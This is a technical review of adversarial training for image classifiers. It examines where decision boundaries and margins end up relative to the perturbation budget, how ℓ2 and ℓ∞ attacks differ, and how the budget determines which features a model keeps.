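The budget multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, so at any given steepness s, the best position for the boundary is the same for every budget, including zero. On separable data, the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weights, so s keeps growing, and the examples with the smallest margins come to account for most of the loss. At s = 100, an example with margin 0.35 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 0.4. Even if the total loss is tiny, almost all of the gradient comes from the closest examples, and gradient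 descent turns the boundary away from them.

The proof assumes two classes, a linear classifier, data separable by a margin larger than the budget, an attack that finds the exact worst perturbation, and gradient descent on the whole training set with small steps. Under these assumptions, adversarial training also speeds up convergence. After T steps of ordinary training, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is of order 1/log T, while Li and colleagues get about 1/√T with adversarial training.

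That fast rate doesn't help the objection much, because Li and colleagues obtain it by choosing the budget according to the number of steps, so that the gap γ − ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The budget is then almost equal to γ, so no classifier can have a smallest margin much larger than the budget. For a fixed budget well below γ, the case that matters here, their bounds imply only logarithmic convergence. The weight vector grows like log t while its component in the wrong direction stays bounded, so halving the angular error requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

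Charles and colleagues instead study how many steps the smallest margin takes to reach the budget. As the budget approaches γ, this number grows polynomially with adversarial training but can grow exponentially with ordinary training. Their worst case has a single training example at (1, 0) and weights that start at (0, 1), at right angles to the best direction. With a step size of 1, ordinary gradient descent needs 9 steps to reach a margin of 0.9, about 1,100 to reach 0.99 and about 5 billion to reach 0.999.

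The polynomial guarantee applies only up to the budget. The experiments used linear classifiers trained on synthetic data with γ = 1 and on two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements with γ of about 1.22, using budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In each case, the smallest margin quickly reached the budget and then grew slowly.

A variant of the perceptron, an old algorithm for linear classifiers, shows how much of the later growth comes from the tail of the logistic loss. Its loss on an example is exactly zero once that example is safe. Charles and colleagues prove that, with adversarial examples, it makes at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates, which is 9 for γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and then stops with every margin at ε or more. The logistic loss keeps increasing the margins, but the difference can be small for a long time.

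If gradient descent could move each margin separately, at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss, then with ε = 0.3 and s = 20, a margin starting at zero would take about as long to get from 0.3 to 0.4 as it took to reach 0.3. Getting from 0.4 to 0.5 would take 7 times as long as reaching 0.3, and getting from 0.5 to 0.6 would take 50 times as long as reaching 0.3. With s = 100, getting from 0.3 to 0.4 would already take about 700 times as long as reaching 0.3. Examples in a real model share weights, so their margins can't move independently, but if they did, this loss would make them pause just past the budget.

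### What changes in the ℓ∞ norm

The sharpest drops in accuracy occurred under ℓ∞ attacks, and for these the linear theorem is less favourable to the objection. An ℓ∞ perturbation can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖θ‖₁, and this sum depends on the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. The budget no longer cancels. Li and colleagues prove that training converges to the direction that solves

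$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,x_i^{\top}\theta-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1\big)$$

where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. This classifier is a compromise between the largest ℓ2 margin and the largest ℓ∞ margin. Its ℓ∞ margin is at least ε, and it approaches the largest possible one as the budget approaches the maximum that the data allow. Li and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks only as 1/log t.

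The compromise can leave a lot of margin unused. Take an image with one informative pixel of value 1 and 783 weakly informative pixels of value 0.1, and let the other class be its negative. Looking only at the informative pixel would give an ℓ∞ margin of 1. The formula above subtracts ε from each pixel value, sets any negative result to zero, and uses the results as weights:

| Training budget | ℓ∞ margin in the limit |
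| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

With a training budget of 0.05, the margin is only 0.12 even after infinitely long training, because the 783 weak pixels keep their weight and an attack can change all of them at once. Training with a budget of 0.1 removes that weight. In this norm, the training budget can determine how large the margins become, whereas in the ℓ2 norm it affects only how fast they grow.

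The margin that training reaches also depends on the optimizer. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the theorem to other descent methods. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, converges to the largest ℓ∞ margin at every budget that the data allow, whereas ordinary gradient descent does not.

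Li and colleagues also had to assume very small steps in this setting. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), the limit they set on the step size shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The newer paper's proof still covers only linear classifiers, but it shows convergence to the same direction with larger steps and at a better rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on unrealistically small steps.

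### Deep networks

The results for deep networks start from ordinary training. Lyu and Li, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), study networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of k when all weights are multiplied by k, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin keeps increasing. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also observed this increase in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

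Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to adversarial training, including training with PGD. For deep linear networks on separable data, they recover the maximum-margin classifier. For non-linear homogeneous networks, they prove that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point, a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, of this problem:

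$$\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f(x';\theta)\ge 1\;\text{ whenever }\;\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here f is the network's score. As Tsilivis and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires that the adversarial loss go to zero and that rescaling the weights not change the worst perturbation.

This supports the objection much less than the linear result does, because "margin" means something different here. The solution has the largest possible score on attacked training images for a given weight norm. Dividing that score by the weight norm gives the distance to the boundary in a linear classifier, but not in a deep network. The constraint above also covers only images within ε of the training data. Small weights limit how fast the score can fall outside that region, but in a network with many layers the limit may be very loose.

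A bias towards large normalized scores can be a bias towards small distances between the data and the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify settings in which every two-layer ReLU network that meets the KKT conditions of the ordinary maximum-margin problem is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. Adversarial training rules out such weaknesses within ε of the training images, but Lyu and Zhu's constraint would allow them just outside.

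A KKT point also need not be the best solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that in many cases it isn't even a local optimum. The residual networks that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 aren't homogeneous, and a review, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), called the implicit bias of such networks poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since extended the margin results to a class of non-homogeneous networks, but for normalized scores rather than distances in image space.

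There is some experimental evidence that training still affects robustness after the network has fitted the attacked data. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On test images, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three runs, so the choice of optimizer still affected robustness. But the test used the training budget, so it doesn't measure how far the margins extended beyond that budget.

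### Finite training and examples that stay unsafe

The theorems describe a limit, and practical training may stop far short of it. With finite weights, gradient descent increases a soft margin, which averages over examples, and only approximately increases the smallest margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference between the two. In a linear classifier, the difference is at most log n divided by s, where n is the number of training examples and s is the steepness. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, log n is 11, so at s = 20 the difference could be as large as 0.55, which exceeds the whole range of perturbations of interest. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes s = 110. The bound therefore becomes informative only when the loss is tiny, about 0.00002 at that steepness for an example with margin 0.4 and a budget of 0.3.

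Training for longer may not solve this. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that in adversarial training, robust error typically falls and then rises again on test images, while it keeps falling on training images. Larger margins on the training set would then not carry over to the test set.

The other requirement is that training make every example safe. Li and colleagues prove that if the budget exceeds γ, the adversarial loss of a linear classifier has its minimum at finite weights, and training becomes equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The steepness then stops growing, so the argument that the closest examples eventually dominate no longer applies. Even deep networks, which can fit far more than linear classifiers, don't always make every example safe. Ding and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with a large ℓ2 budget, many training images still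 had margins close to zero at the end of training.

Unsafe examples could help explain why the datasets differ. Suppose a share p of the training examples have margins of ε + 0.05 and the rest have margins of ε − 0.05. The steepness that minimizes the average logistic loss is then 20 log(p/(1 − p)), which is 92 if 99% of the examples are safe and 8 if 60% are. For an example 0.1 past the budget, the loss falls more than 250 times as fast per unit of margin when 60% are safe as when 99% are. When many examples stay unsafe, a steep score would raise the average loss, so training favors a shallower one, and a larger margin continues to reduce the loss. If so, accuracy should drop most sharply where training makes nearly all examples safe, as on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, and least sharply on CIFAR-10.

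That matches the order of the four settings compared at 1.5 times their budgets, but not the results within MNIST. PGD-0.1 has higher robust accuracy at its own budget than PGD-0.2 does, so its accuracy should drop more sharply, but it drops more gently. This isn't decisive, because those accuracies are for test images and the steepness depends on the training images, but it suggests that the steepness also depends on something other than the share of safe examples.

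PGD-0.1 is also a good test of the objection. PGD-0.3 has the same architecture and has margins above 0.3 on most test images, but training at 0.1 produced almost no margins that large. Any bias gradient descent has towards large margins in these networks did not bring PGD-0.1's margins close to what the data allow. A plausible reason is that the training loss only weakly rewards margins beyond ε.

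A weak push on the boundary doesn't determine where it ends up, however. With a steep score, the training loss is almost the same whether a margin is 0.35 or 0.9, so minimising the loss doesn't favour 0.35. Margins would cluster just past the budget if they all grew from near zero and stalled once they exceeded it, as in the calculation with separately moving margins. They would also cluster there if something else, such as the need to fit images of other classes, drew the boundary inwards. In a network flexible enough to bend its boundary around each training image, the loss alone guarantees neither of these conditions.

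## Where decision boundaries lie relative to the budget

The training loss allows margins to cluster just past the budget but doesn't force them to. Researchers can check whether they cluster there by estimating each image's margin.

### How to estimate a margin

A linear classifier needs no estimate. If its score for an image x is wᵀx + b and the boundary is where the score is zero, the distance from x to the boundary is, as Risse and colleagues prove,

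$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

with q = 2 for ℓ2 perturbations and q = 1 for ℓ∞ perturbations. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the margin is 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm and 1/7, or about 0.14, in the ℓ∞ norm.

Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers use attacks that search for the shortest successful perturbation. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the formula above to jump to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimizes

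$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta)$$

where g is a penalty that stays positive until a wrong class takes the lead. If the constant c is too small, the attack stays close to the original image and fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a longer perturbation than necessary. The program therefore runs a binary search over c. Risse and colleagues raised the number of search steps from 5 to 10 because they found that this improved the results. A third attack, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), rescales the perturbation after each gradient step. It makes the perturbation slightly shorter if the current image fools the network and slightly longer if it doesn't, and it keeps the shortest success.

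All three return a perturbation that causes a misclassification, so their estimates are upper bounds on the margin. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tightened the bound by running many attacks on each image and keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

If an attack's estimate of the margin is below the budget, the true margin is too, but an estimate far above the budget may be too high. If the size of these errors varied from image to image, margins that are close together would look widely spread. The best way to guard against this is to check whether different attacks give similar estimates.

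### A change of slope at the budget

Risse and colleagues proposed that margins cluster at the budget. They plotted ℓ∞ robustness curves for small convolutional networks that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein had trained with a mix of adversarial training and maximum-margin regularization. This regularization enlarges the region around each image in which the network is exactly linear, so that the nearest boundary point lies inside that region and the linear formula gives the margin. The training budgets were 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 4/255 on German traffic signs and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

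On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curve changed slope at about the training budget. Risse and colleagues write that this could be a sign of overfitting to that budget. They suggest that training may have moved the boundaries so that images lay "just beyond this threshold". The model could then have a low robust error without matching more closely what people see as the same image.

The bend at 0.1 shows only that margins are denser above 0.1 than below it. They could still extend far beyond 0.1. PGD-0.1, which Ding and colleagues trained on MNIST with the same budget, also has a bend at 0.1, yet nearly half of its test images have margins above 0.2. The regularization may also have contributed to the bend, since these networks weren't trained on PGD examples alone.

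### Measured ℓ2 margins

Ding and colleagues ran the CW attack on the first 1,000 test images for each of their ℓ2 models. A quarter of the margins lie below the lower quartile and a quarter lie above the upper one:

| Dataset | Model | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Undefended | 1.19 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
| MNIST | PGD-1.0 | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2.33 |
| MNIST | PGD-2.0 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 2.82 |
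| MNIST | PGD-3.0 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 3.39 |
| MNIST | PGD-4.0 | 1.38 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-0.5 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-1.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2.0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |

PGD-1.0's margins on MNIST have a lower quartile of 1.58 and a median almost twice the budget of 1.0, so they do not cluster just past the budget. The undefended network has margins above 1.19 on three quarters of the images, so most images were already safe from perturbations of size 1.0 without adversarial training. PGD-1.0's quartiles are still 0.38 or 0.39 higher than the undefended network's, with almost exactly the same spread between them. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the argument from the loss, in which margins stop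 growing as soon as they pass the budget.

Training with larger budgets spreads the margins out. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles grows from 0.75 for PGD-1.0 to 2.37 for PGD-4.0, because the upper quartile keeps rising while the lower one falls after PGD-2.0. PGD-3.0 has a median of 2.76, so more than half of its margins are below its budget, and a better attack could only lower that median. PGD-2.0's margins are closest to its budget, with the middle half between 1.85 and 2.82, but that range is wider than the undefended network's.

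On CIFAR-10, the middle half of PGD-1.0's margins runs from 0.30 to 1.62, a range wider than the budget of 1.0. If the margins clustered just past 1.0, both quartiles would be closer to it. The median also hardly depends on the budget, staying between 0.88 and 0.96 for every budget from 1.0 to 2.5.

Missed perturbations probably don't account for this spread. If accuracy falls evenly between the tested budgets, the robust accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured with PGD and transfer attacks imply median margins for PGD-1.0 of about 1.93 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10, close to the 1.95 and 0.91 found with CW. These attacks all rely on gradients, so they could miss the same perturbations, but finding those would only lower the measured margins, and the many that are well below the budget would stay there.

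### Images whose margins stay near zero

Ding and colleagues also tracked margins during training. While training a CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, they ran 1,000 steps of DDN on each of the same 500 randomly chosen training images after every epoch. They chose the ℓ2 norm because DDN is fast and effective for it.

At the start of training, most margins were close to zero. The average then grew, and some margins rose above the budget of 2.5, but others stayed near zero throughout. At the end, 37.8% of the 500 images had margins below 0.05, a fiftieth of the budget, with a sampling error of about four percentage points.

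Poor generalization can't explain this, because these are training images. The 37.8% is close to the roughly 35% of test images that PGD-2.5 misclassifies without any attack. Any clustering of this model's margins is at zero. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the weakness they identify in their theorem: lowering the worst-case loss on an unsafe image does not necessarily enlarge its margin.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, examined the images that an adversarially trained network still misclassifies under attack. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and measured how much perturbing each clean image changed the class scores. For an ordinarily trained network tested with random noise, the scores changed more on the images that the noise caused it to misclassify. For the adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD,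 the scores changed less on the images that PGD caused it to misclassify than on the others. Wang and Liu deduce that the boundary lies closer to these misclassified images, since a smaller change in scores is enough to cross it.

They did not measure distances in image space, where the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because any image that PGD fools at 8/255 has a margin of 8/255 or less. The scores also help explain how these images fail. Training seems to have made the network flat around them, so perturbations barely change the scores, but the correct class has little or no lead, so even a slight change is enough. This would match the one-dimensional example from Ding and colleagues, in which a training step flattens the loss curve and shrinks the margin.

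### ℓ∞ margins on CIFAR-10

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then used DeepFool to estimate the margins of the training images it classified correctly. Images between the 40th and 70th percentiles of margin had an average margin slightly above 8/255, and the top 30% were further from the boundary. They left out images for which DeepFool found no small perturbation, so the largest margins are missing.

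An average margin just above the budget in the middle of the ranking doesn't show that margins cluster there, because an average doesn't measure spread. The accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured for PGD-8 give a rough estimate of the spread. If accuracy falls evenly between the tested budgets, the same middle 30% of correctly classified test images have margins from about 7/255 to 12/255, with an average near 10/255. Even this group therefore covers a range more than half as wide as the budget. Liang and colleagues also plotted margins for 10,000 training images under six training methods. They describe differences at small and large margins, with TRADES having the fewest small ones and the most large ones, but they don't report a cluster at 8/255.

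Mean margins can suggest a link to the budget that isn't there. The area under the robustness curve gives these means for the CIFAR-10 models of Ding and colleagues, counting misclassified images as zero:

| Model | Training budget | Approximate mean margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-4 | 4/255 | 6.5/255 |
| PGD-8 | 8/255 | 8.1/255 |
| PGD-12 | 12/255 | 8.7/255 |
| PGD-16 | 16/255 | 8.8/255 |

PGD-8's mean margin is almost exactly its budget, but the other rows suggest this is a coincidence. Training with four times the budget raises the mean by only about a third. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) also reports a mean ℓ∞ distance to the boundary below the training budget for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and its estimate is an upper bound on the true mean.

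Margins can also shrink as training continues. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a way to track this by estimating the average margin with DeepFool after every epoch. Liang and colleagues report that the average clearly falls during ordinary training, and that in adversarial training it falls less and starts falling later. This is consistent with the linear theory's prediction that the smallest margin keeps growing, since the smallest margin can grow while the average falls. But the falling average gives little reason to expect that longer training would move these networks' boundaries far past the budget.

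### Boundaries further away than necessary

Besides the margin itself, researchers can measure how far away the boundary is along a chosen direction v:

$$m(x,v)=\min |a| \quad\text{such that}\quad x+av \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

If v has length 1 in the norm used for the margin, this directional margin is at least as large as the margin itself and can be much larger. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training causes an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions", and that this hurts clean accuracy.

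Liang and colleagues blame the use of one budget for every image. If an image is already near the boundary, a perturbation of the full budget can move it into a region containing images of another class. The network is still trained to give the perturbed image its original label, so it bends its boundary outwards to include that image and misclassifies some of the clean images nearby.

Both papers propose a remedy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add extra examples with deliberately wrong labels during training, a method they call HAT. Liang and colleagues use smaller perturbations for images near the boundary and larger ones for those further away, in a method they call MMAT. They compared both with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

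| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.50% | 47.67% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 48.49% |

Each method gains about two percentage points of clean accuracy with little change in robustness, as one would expect if some of the margin had been unnecessary. The evidence for this explanation is modest, though, because MMAT also changes the loss and trains the network to imitate the scores of a second, less robust network. Its gain may therefore not come from its smaller perturbations.

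A boundary can be close to an image in one direction and far away in others. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measures margins along wave patterns that range from coarse to fine. On several datasets, adversarially trained networks had much larger margins along the fine patterns than ordinarily trained ones. An attacker needs only one direction in which the boundary is close, so extra margin in other directions does not reduce the drop in robust accuracy. Excessive margins in some directions are therefore compatible with a cluster of margins just past the budget.

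### The cluster on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm

The best evidence that margins cluster just beyond the budget comes from MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, where the robustness curves are steep enough to locate the margins without a separate estimate. About 91.5% of PGD-0.3's margins lie between 0.3 and 0.4, so all three quartiles do too, and the middle half spans at most a third of the budget. PGD-0.2 has a similar cluster between 0.2 and 0.3, and both clusters remain under transfer attacks. For PGD-3.0 in the ℓ2 norm, however, the middle half spans more than half the budget and lies mostly below it.

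Measuring accuracy in steps of 0.1 can't show where the margins lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry's model with one of their own, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the input. Mądry's model did better at 0.3, but theirs would have done better at 0.35. Since neither model's accuracy can rise with the budget, Mądry's model must lose at least some of its accuracy between 0.3 and 0.35.

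Margins don't cluster this way in other norms. Schott and colleagues found that the ℓ2 perturbations needed to fool Mądry's model are as small as those for undefended networks. An image with an ℓ∞ margin just above 0.3 can have an ℓ2 margin from about 0.3 to 8.4, depending on how many pixels an attack has to change.

PGD-0.1 is the exception among the MNIST models, with a median margin of about twice its budget. PGD-1.0 in the ℓ2 norm has the same ratio. At both of these budgets, the undefended network already classifies most images correctly. At ℓ∞ budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, the undefended network classifies almost none correctly, so nearly all of the robustness has to come from adversarial training, and the margins are just larger than the budget.

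Fashion-MNIST fits this pattern, though less neatly. Durgule's undefended network had no robust accuracy at 0.1, and the one trained at 0.1 has about 65% of its margins between 0.1 and 0.2 and another 27% at or below 0.1. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the robustness also has to come from adversarial training, but so many images remain unsafe that margins don't cluster at the budget. Margins may therefore cluster just past the budget only when most images start out unsafe at that size and training makes nearly all of them safe. This rule is based on a handful of mostly small networks, and it doesn't explain why the boundary doesn't move further out on MNIST, when models trained at larger budgets show that it can.

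## How the budget decides which features a model keeps

Decision boundaries on MNIST may stay just past the training budget ε because moving them further out would raise the training loss. An image contains many clues to its class, and some withstand larger perturbations than others. If an attacker can reverse a clue within ε, relying on it raises the loss, so the model learns to ignore it. The model keeps a clue that is just strong enough to survive attacks within ε because it still lowers the loss, but a slightly larger attack reverses it.

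### Robust and non-robust features

The usual name for such a clue is a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image:

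$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a robust feature as one that remains predictive after the allowed perturbation. Otherwise, the feature is non-robust. Because the definition depends on the perturbation budget ε, the same feature can be robust at a budget of 0.1 and non-robust at 0.3.

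To test whether ordinary networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which hardly anything else predicted the label. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabeled it as that class. To a person, the new set looks like the original photographs with random labels. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

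A perturbation might also add a trace of the new class's robust features, which would explain some of the 63.3%. This objection is weaker for another version of the experiment, in which all images of one class got the same wrong label. Relying on the robust features would then produce wrong answers, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical image datasets, with perturbations of at most 4/255. On PathMNIST, one of these datasets, non-robust features alone gave 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.55% to 76.08%, which suggests roughly how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring these features.

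It is harder to show that adversarial training makes models robust by removing non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tried to isolate the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values as it did for the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good robust accuracy, which suggested that choosing the features might be enough for robustness. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, ordinary training on images of this kind gives a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training.

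### A cutoff in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each pixel is a feature, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can reduce the margin by ε for each unit of weight on that pixel. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a pixel is therefore worth using only if its correlation with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, is roughly ε or more.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. The classifier trained at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. (This cutoff applies to a pixel's correlation with the label, whereas the thresholds that convolutional networks learn on MNIST apply to its grey value.) At a test budget of 0.2, the ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 14.95% and the adversarially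 trained one 74.65%. They also list a clean accuracy of 70.05% for the adversarially trained classifier, but clean accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy, so one of that classifier's two figures must be a mistake.

When Tsipras and colleagues used ordinary training on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. In this simple case, the choice of features seems to account for the robustness.

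A cutoff at ε doesn't by itself make accuracy drop just past ε. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse an artificial dataset in which one feature equals the label y (1 or −1) 95% of the time and many others are only weakly related to it. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An attack of size 0.08 shifts each mean to −0.04y, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have for the other class. The accuracy of a classifier that averages them then falls below 1%.

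Adversarial training at 0.08 removes all 10,000 weak features and leaves the strong one. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate at every perturbation size below 1, which is more than twelve times its training budget. The perturbation size at which accuracy drops therefore depends on how strong the surviving features are.

### A linear model of the drop

A slightly richer model can produce a sharp drop close to the budget. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network.

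Suppose that feature i has mean yμᵢ, where μᵢ is its strength, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The two classes are equally common, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by ε. A linear classifier adds up the features with weights wᵢ, none of them negative. The worst attack reduces the strength of every feature by ε, which gives a robust accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon)}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

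where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature weaker than ε makes the numerator smaller, so its best weight is zero. For the others, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. The best weights overall are therefore

$$w_i \propto \max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derived this rule for the best linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks. The rule involves the same subtraction as the limit Li and colleagues found for separable data.

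Dividing the scores by the sum of the absolute weights gives the ℓ∞ margins, which have

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i}{\sum_i |w_i|},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The mean margin is thus a weighted average of the strengths of the surviving features. These strengths are all greater than ε, so the mean margin is too.

Suppose σ = 0.2 and there are 600 features of strength 0.05, 100 of strength 0.35 and one of strength 0.9. Ordinary training (ε = 0) uses all 701 features in proportion to their strengths. Training at ε = 0.3 gives the 600 weak features no weight, the 100 medium ones a weight of 0.05 each and the strong one a weight of 0.6. The mean margin is then (100 × 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.9)/(100 × 0.05 + 0.6), or 0.41. Training at ε = 0.4 leaves only the strong feature.

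| Training budget | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Accuracy at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.4 | at 0.45 | at 0.6 | at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 62.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 50.0% |

The training budget affects where accuracy drops by changing which features the classifier relies on. Training at 0.3 removes the weak features, and accuracy now falls at around 0.41 instead of 0.22. The classifier would do far better at larger perturbations if it relied on the strong feature alone, but training at 0.3 keeps the medium features because they raise robust accuracy at that budget from 99.87% to 99.995%. Keeping them lowers robust accuracy at 0.45 by 92 points.

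The classifier trained at 0.3 is the best possible linear classifier at that budget, so more training couldn't improve it. The drop here therefore doesn't come from stopping training too early, as it might with the logistic loss.

Averaging over many similar features makes the drop steep. If a classifier gives n equally strong features the same weight, the noise in their average has standard deviation σ/√n, but an attacker who shifts every feature by ε also shifts the average by ε. With 100 features, the standard deviation of the margins is 0.02, so nearly all examples have almost the same margin, and accuracy collapses when ε reaches that margin. With a single feature, the standard deviation is 0.2, and accuracy declines gradually, as the last row of the table shows.

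Accuracy doesn't always drop close to the budget. No feature in this example has a strength between 0.05 and 0.35, so training at 0.1 already puts the margins around 0.37. A similar gap might explain why PGD-0.1 has margins of about twice its budget on MNIST. But without an independent measure of the strength of MNIST's features, this explanation can fit almost any accuracy curve after the fact.

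For accuracy to drop just beyond the budget ε however large ε is, many features must be only slightly stronger than ε at every budget. Suppose that the number of features falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the strength rises by some amount τ. The mean margin is then ε + 2τ for every budget. With τ = 0.05, the margins are around 0.2 after training at ε = 0.1 and around 0.4 after training at ε = 0.3.

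But training at 0.3 also leaves about 55 times fewer features to average over, which makes the margins spread about seven times as widely. The drop should therefore become gentler as the training budget grows. It does on CIFAR-10, though many other things could cause this. On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the drop is much steeper for PGD-0.2 and PGD-0.3 than for PGD-0.1, so a model with fixed features of this kind predicts the wrong trend there.

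The cutoff is also specific to the ℓ∞ norm. For ℓ2 attacks on two equally common classes with equal noise in every feature, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best ordinary classifier is already the most robust one. The training budget then changes nothing. When the noise differs between features, the budget does matter, but it only shifts weight from some features to others. According to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), the best weights are proportional to

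$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$$

up to notation, where Σ is the covariance of the noise and λ grows with the budget.

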